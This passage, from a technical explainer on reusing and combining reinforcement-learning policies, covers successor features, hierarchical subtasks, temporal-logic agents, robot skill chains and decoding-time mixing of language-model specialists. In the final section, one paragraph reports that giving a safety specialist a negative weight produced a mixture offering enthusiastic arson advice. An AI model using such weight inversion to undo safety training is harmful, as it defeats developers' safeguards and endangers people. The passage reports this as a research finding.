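| S, take the passage | 8.1 | 14.4 | 16.2 |
| M, leave by Z | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| M, go back to S | 9 | 12.96 | 18 |

At M, both old policies go back to S and leave by their usual exit, so taking the passage is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10, or 8.1. Leaving at once is worth 10, so the agent does that instead.

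But at M, the same agent would choose Z, which scores 16, over going back, which scores 9, so the passage is really worth 14.4 to it. The score is too low because it is calculated as if the agent will return to an old policy after one step, when the agent will actually choose afresh at each step. Hunt and colleagues call the method pessimistic for this reason, and they call adding action values optimistic. The true values in the table lie between the two. This pessimism is also why the method missed chances to satisfy two goals at once on their grids.

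A second round would correct the mistake, because the agent would then evaluate its new policy, which leaves by Z whenever it is at M. But that policy did not exist before the goals were combined, as with learners that evaluate the policy in use. Barreto and colleagues note that after the first round, the newest policy is at least as good as all the others everywhere, so the old ones contribute nothing more. From then on, the agent is doing ordinary policy improvement, a standard way to solve a task from scratch.

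The rat can make a similar mistake with the order of the cheeses. If the pink cheese is moved to (3, 1) and each small cheese is worth 0.7, the method compares a walk past the blue cheese alone with a walk past the pink one alone, and chooses the blue. After eating it, the rat switches to B and walks a total of 12.17 units. Eating the pink cheese first would have shortened the walk to 11.09 units and raised its value slightly, from 1.101 to 1.106.

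Barreto and colleagues also limit how far the method can fall short of the optimum. With exact values, the shortfall in any action value is at most

(2/(1 − γ)) · φ_max · (distance from the new weights to the nearest weights already solved),

where φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector. The formula captures the idea that an agent should do well on a goal that resembles one it has mastered. It is very cautious, however. At the junction it permits a shortfall of 226, while the largest actual one is about 4.

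### Enough policies for every weighting

A larger collection of old policies can remove the shortfall. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, use a convex coverage set, which contains an optimal policy for every possible weighting of the features. Generalised policy improvement over such a set is always optimal, because it is guaranteed to do at least as well as the best policy in the set.

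At the junction, suppose goal A has weight w and goal B has weight 1 − w. From S, leaving by X is worth 10w, leaving by Y is worth 10(1 − w), and going through the passage to Z is worth 7.2 whatever the weights. Z is best for any w between 0.28 and 0.72, so a coverage set needs three policies. If the reward at Z is only 4, the passage is worth 3.6 and is never best, so the two base policies are enough.

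Alegre and colleagues give an algorithm for finding such a set. It first solves the goals that put all the weight on one feature. Then it looks for "corner weights", where the best policy found so far changes from one to another. An earlier theorem shows that the largest possible improvement is always at one of these corners, so the algorithm solves only the goals there.

When the reward at Z is 8, the algorithm first solves the goals w = 1 and w = 0 and finds X and Y. Their values cross at w = ½, where each is worth 5. Solving that goal finds the passage, which is worth 7.2 and creates new corners at w = 0.28 and w = 0.72. Solving at these corners finds nothing better, so the algorithm stops with three policies after solving five goals. If the reward at Z were 4, it would stop after solving three goals.

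The set can be large even when it contains only a small fraction of the possible policies. Suppose an agent passes 20 places in a fixed order and chooses between two options at each, and the rate at which the options trade off the goals differs from place to place. The agent has about a million (2²⁰) deterministic policies. With two goals, the choices flip one at a time as the weight shifts from one goal to the other, so 21 policies cover every weighting. Covering every weighting can take 211 policies with three goals and 1,351 with four.

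Alegre and colleagues hoped to avoid learning such large sets in full, since generalised policy improvement can produce policies that the agent never learned. They tested this in Deep Sea Treasure, a standard task in which a submarine must balance the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it. Combining three learned policies reproduced every policy in the coverage set. This does not always work, however. At the junction, combining X and Y never produces the route to Z.

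On a simulated robot arm with four targets, the algorithm solved the problem after learning five policies, while competing ways of choosing what to practise had not matched it after three times as many rounds. Until the fifth policy was learned, choosing among the policies at every step also did clearly better than following the best single policy for the whole run. Alver and Precup's *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) proposes a smaller collection, with one policy per feature, each trained to seek that feature and avoid the others. According to Alegre and colleagues, the guarantee for this collection holds only without discounting and when the outcome of every action is certain. The collection performed poorly in their discounted version of the four-room task.

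### Reuse without new experience

An agent with a library of policies may have no chance to train further. *LEVER* (Vitenko, Ibrahim and Amer-Yahia, 2026) studies this case with a system that uses only stored records. Given a task described in ordinary language, such as finding the fastest exit while collecting gold, the system retrieves suitable policies and uses summaries based on successor features to estimate how well they would do. If no single policy is good enough, it combines them.

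In grid worlds where each action always has the same result, the combined policies matched and sometimes beat policies trained from scratch, with much less computation. These results were for γ = 0, where only the next reward counts, so adding action values is exact. Even then, the system can go wrong if the records lack a move the new task requires. Performance fell when good behaviour depended on rewards many steps ahead.

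For policies stored as neural networks, Vitenko and colleagues approximate generalised policy improvement by taking the highest action value that any policy has for its own old goal. The guarantee does not cover this approximation. At M, an agent using it would value leaving by Z at 8 and going back at 9, so it would go back, although leaving by Z is worth 16 on the combined goal.

### Do people reuse old strategies?

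People often face familiar surroundings with new priorities, as when they visit the same supermarket with a different shopping list. In *Multi-task reinforcement learning in humans*, Tomov, Schulz and Gershman (2021) tested how people adapt. Participants made two choices in a row to reach outcomes with several features, and the value of each feature changed from task to task. In three exploratory experiments and a large preregistered one, participants who learned the task tended to reuse policies they already knew when the values changed. A minority seemed instead to estimate a choice's value from its value in similar tasks.

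Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues (2025), in *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, looked for the same strategy in the brain. In a scanner, 38 people played a game about collecting stolen gems. Each of four cities held three kinds of gem in different amounts, and each trial began with a price for each kind, which could be negative. The player picked a city, and the profit was the number of gems of each kind times its price, added up over the three kinds.

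In each of six blocks, players first had 32 training trials with feedback. Four sets of prices appeared, and the best choice was always one of the same two cities. Then 20 test trials with four new sets of prices and no feedback were mixed in with further training. On the test trials, one of the two neglected cities was always best, though only by a little:

| Prices of the three gems | Better of the two old choices | Worse of the two old choices | Best city overall |
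|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −1, −1 | 80 | −100 | 90 |
| −1, 1, 1 | 160 | 40 | 180 |
| 1, −1, 1 | 180 | −120 | 200 |
| 1, 1, −1 | 240 | 60 | 250 |

Players chose one of the two old cities on 69% of test trials, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they chose an old city, they picked the better of the two 93% of the time, so they were not simply repeating a habit. They earned an average of 147 points per test trial. Random choice would have earned 77, always choosing the better old city 165, and always choosing the best city overall 180.

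About half of the players followed this pattern fully, and the others only in part. With the last set of prices in the table, choices split evenly between the better old city and the best city. Those prices were the least like any from training, so some players may have been judging by similarity.

The brain recordings gave partial support. Hall-McMaster and colleagues trained a program to recognise from brain activity which city a player was seeing, then applied it to the test trials. It gave the better old city an average probability of 28.1% from activity in visual areas and 25.9% from activity in part of the prefrontal cortex, compared with 25% by chance. Players with a stronger signal in the visual areas also reused the better city more often. But the researchers found no sign of the gem numbers for the old cities, which a brain using successor features would need to work out the profit.

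The experiment also tests something narrower than generalised policy improvement. Each trial had only one decision, so nothing after it could depend on the policy. Strict generalised policy improvement would score all four cities correctly and pick the best one, just as it picks Z at M. The model that fits the players is limited to the cities that were best in training, which amounts to choosing among whole policies. Hall-McMaster and colleagues acknowledge that a single-step task can't distinguish successor features from ordinary memory of each city. Players might have planned with incomplete knowledge of the cities, and those who remembered the neglected cities less accurately did reuse old choices more. Players also had little reason to look further, since only 10 or 20 points were at stake.

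Tasks with many steps are harder for the theory to explain. *NiceWebRL* (2025) describes experiments in which Carvalho and colleagues had people move through a grid world and a larger world resembling two-dimensional Minecraft. During training, the best paths passed within sight of an object that became the goal only later. An old policy that passes an object without collecting it has a successor feature of zero for that object, so generalised policy improvement would assign no value to heading towards it until it was one step away. People could still reach such objects, although they tended to reuse parts of their old paths even when a shorter route existed.

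*Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (2025) offers an explanation called Multitask Preplay, in which people learning one task replay their experience and imagine pursuing other goals that were within reach at the time. If one of those goals later became the real one, they would already have a rough solution. That solution would often keep part of a path they had actually taken, because the imagined route branches off from it. The same procedure helped an artificial agent handle 10,000 new environments in which similar goals tended to occur together.

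## Pursuing one goal after the other

An agent that finishes one goal before starting the next doesn't have to blend the two behaviours. Behaviour A controls the agent until its goal is complete, then behaviour B takes over from the state where A stopped. B can always continue because a policy gives an action for every state. Engineers often build robots this way because short tasks are easier to learn than long ones.

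But two optimal behaviours can still make a poor sequence, for three reasons:

- A may end in a place from which B is expensive or impossible.
- B may undo what A achieved.
- Both behaviours may include a step that the agent needs to take only once.

Suppose a bakery and a post office are next door, 20 minutes' walk from home. The best way to buy bread and come home takes 40 minutes of walking, and so does the best way to post a letter and come home. Doing one errand and then the other takes 80 minutes because it repeats the walk, while a single trip for both takes 40. The rat walked 11.31 units instead of 9.66 for the same reason, since both of its behaviours end with a walk to the big cheese.

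### The cost of a hand-off

Finishing the first goal in a bad place can hurt overall performance much more than repeating a step. Suppose a task has two stages, and the agent can leave the first by either of two exits.

| Exit from stage one | Cost of stage one | Cost of stage two from there | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Right | 2 | 1 | 3 |

An agent that optimises each stage separately leaves by the left exit. This subtracts 1 from the first stage and adds 9 to the second, for a total of 11 instead of 3. Neither behaviour contains a mistake, and the second is the best possible from its bad starting point. The possible loss is unlimited, since the left exit could lead to a dead end.

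As at the junction, the two policies alone don't contain enough information to choose correctly. If stage two cost less than 2 from the left exit, that exit would be the right choice, but both policies could still be the same.

### The Sussman anomaly

The best-known example of one goal undoing another comes from Gerald Sussman's doctoral research, published as a book in 1975. Three blocks are on a table, with C on top of A and B by itself. The agent can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. Its two goals are to get A onto B and to get B onto C.

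In the table, a semicolon marks each point where the agent turns to the other goal.

| Plan | Moves | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A onto B first | C to table, A onto B; A to table, B onto C; A onto B | 5 |
| B onto C first | B onto C; B to table, C to table, A onto B; A to table, B onto C; A onto B | 7 |
| Interleaved | C to table; B onto C; A onto B | 3 |

If the agent starts by putting A on B, it has to take A off again to move B. If it starts by putting B on C, it builds a tower on top of A that it has to dismantle to move A. The interleaved plan has no wasted moves. It consists of the two moves that the first goal needs by itself, with the second goal's one move between them.

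This plan can also be seen as achieving the second goal first, by moving C to the table and then B onto C. This takes two moves instead of one, but it leaves A free for the final move. An agent that always takes the shortest route to its current goal would never choose the longer route.

Planning programs in the early 1970s often finished one goal before turning to the next, so they could not find the three-move plan. Most modern planners can interleave work on different goals. Gupta and Nau (1991), in *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning*, proved that finding the shortest plan for stacking blocks is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They also showed that this difficulty does not come from goals undoing each other, as in Sussman's example. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* describes a simple method that finds the shortest plan for problems without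 "deadlocks" in time proportional to the cube of the problem's size.

A deadlock occurs, for example, when A is on B, C is on D, and the goal is to swap A and C. Neither block can go straight to its destination because the other is in the way, so one of them has to go to the table first. Either will do in this small case, but in a large problem, moving one well-chosen block may break several deadlocks at once. Gupta and Nau trace the difficulty to working out which of several actions will best help with multiple goals.

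### Recursive and hierarchical optimality

Dietterich (1999), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, distinguishes two standards for an agent whose programmer has divided a task into subtasks:

- A policy is recursively optimal if the policy for each subtask is the best one for that subtask, given the policies of any smaller subtasks it uses.
- A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest total reward of all policies that respect the division into subtasks.

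In the hand-off example, the plan that costs 11 is recursively optimal and the plan that costs 3 is hierarchically optimal. Dietterich illustrates the difference with a maze of two rooms joined by two doors. A robot starts in the left room, must reach a goal in the right room and receives a reward of −1 for each move. The programmer defines one subtask as leaving the left room and the other as reaching the goal, so the robot heads for the nearer door. The expected total reward for reaching the goal is −2 from the upper door and −6 from the lower one. If the robot starts one step nearer to the lower door, it therefore gains 1 on the way to the door and loses 4 on the way to the goal.

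Even a hierarchically optimal policy may not be optimal for the whole task, because the way the task is divided can rule out the best behaviour. If the bread errand ends only at home and doesn't allow the agent to post letters, no policy that follows the division can do both errands in one trip.

Dietterich's method targets recursive optimality so that an agent can learn a subtask without reference to what comes before or after it, and reuse the result elsewhere. The method still estimates the value of what follows each subtask, called the completion function. In one example, a taxi earns 20 for delivering a passenger and loses 1 for every action. Collecting the passenger takes two actions, and delivery takes eight more. The completion function after collection is therefore 20 − 8 = 12, and the whole trip is worth 10. The agent uses the 12 to decide what to do next in the main task, but learns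 the policy for collecting the passenger without it.

Ignoring the context also means that if the two doors are equally near, leaving by either is optimal for the subtask, although one may be much worse for the rest of the task. Dietterich's method breaks such ties in a fixed order, which ensures that learning settles on a single policy, but not necessarily the better one.

A careless definition of when a subtask is finished can even produce an endless loop. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the programmer counts the right-hand subtask as finished when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most cells, a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot walks back into the left room, leaves it again and never reaches the goal. The programmer can prevent this by counting only the goal as success.

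### Passing the later cost back

The robot in the maze would choose the correct door if it received an extra reward of −2 for leaving by the upper door and −6 for leaving by the lower one. Similarly, if stage two's costs of 10 and 1 were added to the exits of stage one, an agent would compare 11 with 3 instead of 1 with 2. The behaviour for each stage can then be optimal by itself and also be part of the optimal behaviour for the combined goal.

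The difficulty is finding these exit values. If the stages come in a fixed order, the agent can solve the last one first and work backwards. But if it can return to an earlier stage, each stage's exit values depend on those of the other stages. Dietterich describes a solution that Dean and Lin published in 1995. Their algorithm starts with guessed exit values, solves every subtask, recalculates the exit values under the resulting policy, and repeats. They proved that this leads to a hierarchically optimal policy. However, the agent must solve every subtask again in each round, which is not always faster than solving the undivided task.

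The repair also makes a behaviour less reusable. If an agent has learned to leave by the right exit because stage two is easier from there, it may have to relearn stage one when a different stage follows.

### Keeping a result for every exit

An agent can plan stage one without knowing what follows if it finds the best way to every exit, not just the lowest-cost one. In the hand-off example, it would store a cost of 1 for the left exit and 2 for the right. Once it knows the next stage, it only has to add the later cost from each exit and compare the two totals.

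Chance complicates this, because an agent may not be able to guarantee which exit it will reach. *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2024) studies large tasks made of smaller ones, such as navigating a building made of rooms. Its string diagrams are formulas that specify which exits lead to which entrances. The agent tries to maximise its chance of reaching one final exit.

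In one example, an agent can follow either of two policies to cross a room with two exits. The first policy reaches the first exit with probability 0.2 and the second exit with probability 0.4. The second policy reaches them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. Otherwise, the agent gets stuck. Let x be the probability of eventual success from the first exit and y the probability from the second. The first policy then succeeds with probability 0.2x + 0.4y and the second with probability 0.3x + 0.1y, so the second is better only if x is more than three times y. The values of x and y cannot be determined from the room alone.

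Watanabe and colleagues therefore compute a Pareto curve for each room. This is the set of combinations of exit probabilities in which no policy can raise the chance of one exit without lowering the chance of another. They prove that an agent loses nothing by ignoring all policies off the curve, even when it can go back and forth between rooms. Their method has three steps:

1. For each different type of room, it approximates the curve by giving the exits various weights and finding the best policy for each weighting.
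2. It replaces the room with a miniature that has only the entrances, the exits and one action for each stored point on the curve.
3. It joins the miniatures together and solves the resulting small task.

The first step resembles the search for coverage sets by Alegre and colleagues, with exits in place of goals.

The new method can save a great deal of time and memory when rooms repeat. Watanabe and colleagues tested it on a grid of 100 × 100 rooms with one-way doors. Each room had 101 × 101 cells, and the whole task had about 110 million states. An ordinary solver ran out of memory, while the new method finished in 32 seconds. There were only 14 types of room, and 155 stored points were enough to describe them all. For a chain of 2,000 rooms, the new method cut the time from 258 seconds to 22.

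With two-way doors, the ordinary solver was faster. On a grid of small rooms with about 850,000 states, it took 19 seconds, while the new method had not finished after 15 minutes. Rooms with more than three exits are a problem for the new method because each exit adds a dimension to the trade-off.

Approximate curves can also be misleading when an agent can return to its starting point. Suppose each attempt to leave a room succeeds with a probability between 0.001 and 0.009 and brings the agent back to try again with probability 0.99. The agent's overall chance of success is the chance per attempt divided by 0.01, so it could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9.

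Storing different policies for what might come next is an older idea. In 1998, Parr's *Flexible Decomposition Algorithms for Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Problems* described algorithms that build a collection of policies for each part of a task, such as a room in a building. They repeatedly search for the values of the exit states at which the current collection does worst, then add a policy for those values. An agent can reuse a room's collection in another building that contains the same room, but for some tasks the collection grows exponentially with the number of states in the room.

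*Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching* (2024) combines the two repairs. It passes the current estimates of the exit values back to each room and checks whether the stored results are accurate enough for those values. If they aren't, it solves the room for those values only and stores the result. This avoids computing parts of the curve that the rest of the task doesn't need.

### Agents that pursue one subgoal at a time

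An instruction such as "go to a blue square and then to a green one" is a sequence of subgoals. Researchers write such instructions in linear temporal logic and train a single agent to follow instructions it has not seen before. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) presents GenZ-LTL, a method that gives the agent only its current subgoal. The method lists the subgoals that would bring the agent closer to completing the instruction and picks the one with the highest estimated value. If the agent runs out of time to reach that subgoal, the method rules it out and picks another.

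*LTL2Action* (2021) describes how such an agent can fail. The agent has to go to a blue square and then to either a red or a green one, depending on the instruction, and doors lock behind it. If it receives only the subgoal "blue", it may go to a blue square from which it can no longer reach the right colour. This agent succeeded half the time, whereas one that received the whole instruction earned the maximum reward.

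*Jaxolotl* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026) compared six methods under the same conditions, with ten separately trained agents for each. In the simplest test, an agent steps onto one of two conveyor belts and can't get off. Both belts offer every subgoal except the last, which only one belt reaches. The two methods whose agents see one subgoal at a time fell to a 50% success rate, the same as always taking one belt. The others mostly kept high success rates even when the deciding subgoal was the 32nd.

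In a harder test, a simulated robot moved among coloured zones, and entering a purple zone permanently removed all the green ones. The robot therefore had to avoid purple zones whenever it would need a green one later.

| Method | What the agent receives | Success |
|---|---|---|
| StructLTL | whole task | 92.7% |
| DeepLTL | whole task | 83.6% |
| GenZ-LTL | current subgoal | 70.0% |
| SemLTL | whole task | 67.5% |
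| GCRL-LTL | current subgoal | 66.9% |
| LTL2Action | whole task | 44.2% |

GCRL-LTL plans a complete sequence of subgoals in advance, but the policy that moves the robot receives only the current one, so it can't take later subgoals into account when choosing how to reach it. SemLTL's agents received the whole task and still did no better, so they evidently hadn't learned to use the extra information. LTL2Action's training never properly stabilised.

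*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026), which introduced StructLTL, gives a more direct measure. Told to reach either purple or red, and later green, the agent avoided purple at the first step in 95% of cases. Ruling out a subgoal after a time-out, as GenZ-LTL does, does not help here because the green zones are gone by then.

Jackermeier and Abate also helped develop StructLTL and DeepLTL, so they had a stake in the comparison. However, their versions of all six methods came within 1.1 percentage points of the original programs on the ordinary zone task.

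Where hand-offs matter less, taking one subgoal at a time works very well. On the general sets of finite tasks, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 99% to 100% of cases in three environments, compared with 90% to 95% for StructLTL. It helped that GenZ-LTL's designers had reduced its agents' observations by hand to what mattered for the current subgoal. This simplification also protected GenZ-LTL's performance when Jackermeier and colleagues increased the number of zones that instructions could mention. Without this simplification, GenZ-LTL had lost most of its success with eleven zones. StructLTL declined sharply beyond nine.

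### Robot skills in a chain

Robots that carry out a series of separately trained skills have the same problem. In *Foresight Residual RL for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation with Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated an arm that had to grasp a wrench, fit it over a nut and turn the nut. They started from a general-purpose robot model and trained a small correction to its movements for each of the three skills.

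Training usually gives a skill the same reward for every success, so a loose grasp counts as much as a firm one, even though the wrench may slip later. Liu and colleagues instead multiplied the reward by the predicted chance that the next skill would succeed. To make this prediction, they trained the last skill first. Then they collected 2,560 successful end states of the skill before it, ran the next skill five times from each, and trained a network to predict the success rate from camera images.

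The table gives each skill's success rate from a good starting position, the product of the three rates, and the robot's success rate on the whole task.

| Reward for each skill | Grasp | Insert | Turn | Product | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own success | 98.4% | 92.2% | 99.2% | 90.0% | 54.5% |
| Its own success × the next skill's chance | 95.7% | 91.4% | 99.8% | 87.3% | 85.6% |

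The new reward did not make the separate skills more reliable, but the whole task succeeded far more often. Training for grasping alone had made the model grasp more reliably, but it had worsened the hand-off because the grasps were less useful. The network's average score for grasps was 0.64 with the original model, 0.32 after training for grasping alone, and 0.73 after training with the new reward.

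This is the first of the two repairs, since it uses the later skill's performance to evaluate the earlier one. It required 12,800 trial runs at each of the two hand-offs, and changing a later skill would make some of them out of date. The network also accounts for only the next skill, so a grasp that allowed a good insertion but a poor turn would still score well. The results come from one task in simulation.

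*Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (Wagh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies household tasks in which a simulated robot performs a chain of three skills, such as opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and putting a bowl in a cabinet. It focuses on the ten chains with the worst results. The skills in these chains succeeded 79% of the time on average when tested separately. When the robot performed them in sequence, 88.5% of runs completed the first skill, 34.3% the first two and 7.6% all three.

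To find the cause, the researchers returned parts of the scene to their usual positions whenever the robot got stuck:

| What the researchers restored | Runs completing all three skills |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.8% |
| Robot arm | 13.2% |
| Arm and drawer | 21.2% |
| Arm and objects left lying around | 26.8% |
| Everything | 51.8% |

(The 9.8% comes from a smaller set of runs than the 7.6%.) The object the robot had to handle next was usually within a centimetre of its normal place. The next skill failed because of things it didn't need, such as an open drawer. When the robot retried from the point where the chain had broken down, all eight tries failed, whereas at least one of eight always succeeded from a normal start.

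These skills are not strictly optimal policies, because the robot learned each one by copying demonstrations that always began with a tidy scene. A learned behaviour can therefore fail when it takes over from another, even if the task is no harder from that point.

Wagh and colleagues trained another skill to put the drawer back and a monitor to detect when the robot was stuck. After extra training of the original skills, 26.5% of runs completed the chain, compared with 12.9% when the robot moved its arm back and tried again. But restoring the scene can undo an earlier goal. In one chain where the next skill had to use the drawer, adding restoration lowered the success rate from 32% to 21%. On a real robot arm, a similar procedure rescued 3 of 21 failed attempts, and none of 19 succeeded without it.

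### Mistakes that accumulate

A longer sequence gives an agent more opportunities to fail, even if every hand-off is perfect. Three skills that each succeed 79% of the time, and fail independently, all succeed only 49% of the time. In general, if each step succeeds independently with probability p, then t steps in a row succeed with probability p^t. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 in a row, which rises to 693 if it gets 99.9% right.

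Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured this kind of failure in language models with a task that required no planning. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn, they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but Qwen3-32B, the best model tested without written reasoning, had less than an even chance of having made no mistakes after 15 turns. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would give the same result.

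Accuracy fell as the task went on. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, the models made more new mistakes, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reason in writing before they answer did not have this weakness. GPT-5, the best of those available in 2025, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

Greater reliability solves this problem but doesn't fix a bad hand-off. An agent that carries out both stages of the earlier example perfectly still incurs a total penalty of 11 instead of 3. In the wrench task, ordinary training raised the success rate of the insertion skill from 45.7% to 92.2%. Yet the whole task succeeded only 54.5% of the time, no more often than with a version of the original model that had learned the task as a whole.

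An overall success rate doesn't show whether an agent pursued a subgoal short-sightedly or failed to carry out its plan. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on AI agents and finds that agents that are good at the parts of a task often fail at the whole. In one example, a 2024 test of travel planning, GPT-4 produced an acceptable itinerary only 0.6% of the time, although it met individual requirements far more often. Some agents lost track of the whole trip while working on one part, which resembles short-sighted pursuit of a subgoal. Others forgot requirements they had already dealt with, which is a failure to carry out the plan.

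A more informative test is to correct the agent's situation partway through and let it continue. When Wagh and colleagues restored the whole scene, success rose to about the 49% expected from independent failures, although this also gave the robot another try. Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with correct ones. Accuracy at the hundredth turn was much higher than with a record full of errors, but still lower than at the first turn, so the length of the record also reduced accuracy.

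## Combining separately trained language models

Developers want language models to be helpful, safe, accurate and brief, but these goals often conflict. Refusing may be the safest response to a risky question, but it is rarely helpful. Developers usually score responses for each goal, add up the weighted scores and train one model to maximise the total. Every new set of weights requires another round of training. Shi and colleagues point out that a developer usually has only a few goals, whereas users may want any number of weightings. Training one model for each goal and choosing the mixture later would require much less training.

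A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the model is the policy. The separately trained models, or specialists, usually start as copies of the same reference model.

### Averaging parameters or multiplying probabilities

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Rewarded soups, a method that Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, averages the parameters of the specialists:

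θ = w·θ_A + (1 − w)·θ_B

The result is a single model that takes no more compute to run than one specialist. However, the specialists must have the same architecture and starting point.

Averaging parameters can fail because different parameters can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by u and then by v. It multiplies by 6 if u = 2 and v = 3, and also if u = −2 and v = −3. Averaging the two versions gives u = v = 0, so the output is always zero. Shi and colleagues describe a similar symmetry in attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another. They also prove that with a KL penalty, the optimal policy for a weighted goal may not match any average of the specialists' parameters.

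Their own method, multi-objective decoding, runs the specialists side by side and combines their outputs. At each step, it gives every possible next token the score

π_A(token | text so far)^w · π_B(token | text so far)^(1−w)

and adds the token with the highest score to the response. The specialists can differ in size and architecture but must divide text into the same tokens. Running several models at once takes more memory and computation than running one.

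In 2024, Shi and colleagues tested the method on specialists made from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, it earned 12.8% more reward overall than averaging the specialists' parameters. For summaries of Reddit posts, it also generally beat models trained directly on the weighted rewards. Those models did better at balancing harmlessness with humour, but they required a separate training run for every weighting.

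Another experiment combined a 7-billion-parameter coding specialist with two 13-billion-parameter specialists, one trained for safety and one for general quality. The table gives their scores on standard tests. Higher scores are better except in the last column.

| Model or weights (coding, safety, general) | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding specialist | 49.1 | 33.0 | 41.7 | 5.0 |
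| Safety specialist | 48.3 | 45.5 | 26.2 | 0 |
| General specialist | 49.4 | 49.5 | 27.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 55.7 | 48.5 | 22.0 | 0.01 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 53.0 | 44.0 | 45.1 | 0.58 |

With nearly equal weights, the mixture was better at reasoning than any specialist but worse at coding than all of them. Putting most of the weight on the coding specialist raised the mixture's coding score above that specialist's own. Users may therefore have to try several weightings to find a good one, which is quick when no training is involved.

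The weights can be negative, so a specialist trained for safety can be used to make another model less safe. Shi and colleagues combined a specialist for better answers with one for safer answers, using weights of 5 and −4. The harmlessness score fell from −8.3 for the first specialist alone to −14.9, and the mixture gave enthusiastic advice on burning down a house. Averaging the specialists' parameters with the same weights produced only one word, repeated many times.

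### Why multiplying token by token is not exact

With a KL penalty, the product formula is exact for a single decision, and a whole response can count as a single decision. But the products must then be rescaled to add up to 1 over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens, so in practice systems multiply and rescale only the probabilities of the next token.

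Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026), in *Metropolis–Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*, call this local product decoding. They give an example where it fails even though both specialists are exactly optimal. Each response has two tokens. The first is 0 or 1 and the second is − or +, and all four responses are equally likely under the reference policy. Under goal A, the response "1 +" has a reward of 1.1β and "1 −" has a reward of −1.1β, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. Under goal B, these two rewards are swapped. Responses that start with 0 have zero reward under both goals.

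With equal weights, the rewards average to zero for every response, so the optimal policy for the combined goal is the reference policy, which gives each response a probability of ¼.

| Response | Specialist A | Specialist B | Square root of the product | Exact policy | Token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 − | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 0 + | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
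| 1 − | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| 1 + | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |

Both specialists start with 1 with probability 5/8. This is the best choice for each goal alone, because the specialist then picks its preferred second token 90% of the time. Since both specialists assign the same probabilities to the first token, multiplying these and rescaling leaves the 5/8 unchanged. But after a 1, their preferences for the second token cancel out, so starting with 1 no longer has an advantage, and the exact policy does it only half the time. The summed action values at the junction were too high for the same reason.

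To choose the first token correctly, the decoder would have to multiply each candidate's score by the sum of the products over everything that could follow it. That sum is 1 after a 0, where the specialists agree, and 2 × √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.6, after a 1. The two first tokens then have equal scores, since 3/8 × 1 = 5/8 × 0.6. Kurennoy and colleagues note that the logarithm of this sum, multiplied by −β, corresponds to the correction that Hunt and colleagues derived for averaged action values. In real text, calculating the sum means adding up all possible continuations, which local decoding was meant to avoid.

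### Correcting complete responses

An alternative is to generate several complete responses and choose among them. At each token, the products of the specialists' probabilities add up to 1 if the specialists agree and to less if they do not. Multiplying these totals along a response gives ρ, which is lower the more the specialists disagreed. The exact probability of a response is proportional to ρ times its probability under local decoding. In the example, ρ is 1 for responses that start with 0, and 0.6 for the others.

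Kurennoy and colleagues analyse a correction based on the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution that is hard to sample from directly. The decoder generates M responses independently, takes the first as its current choice, and goes through the rest in order. Each response replaces the current choice if its ρ is higher. If its ρ is lower, it replaces the current choice with a probability equal to its ρ divided by the current choice's ρ. This takes no further training and no reward model, because the decoder records ρ as it generates each response.

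In the example, a second response lowers the probability of starting with 1 from 0.625 to 0.531, and a third lowers it to 0.508. Each extra response cuts the remaining error by three quarters. A simpler rule, which picks one response at random with odds proportional to ρ, lowers the probability only to 0.566 with two responses. The paper's main theorem shows that, for any number of responses, the Metropolis–Hastings rule comes at least as close to the exact policy as the simpler rule.

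Kurennoy and colleagues trained two language models to solve school maths problems, one for accuracy and one for brevity, and combined them with three different weightings. The average KL divergence between local decoding and the exact policy was at least 0.74, 1.64 and 1.33 for the three weightings, compared with 0.03 in the example. On 1,319 test questions, choosing among three responses made answers 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate and 11 to 26 tokens shorter. Choosing among 17 made them 1.1 to 1.3 points more accurate and 16 to 42 tokens shorter, so most of the improvement in accuracy came from the first two extra responses.

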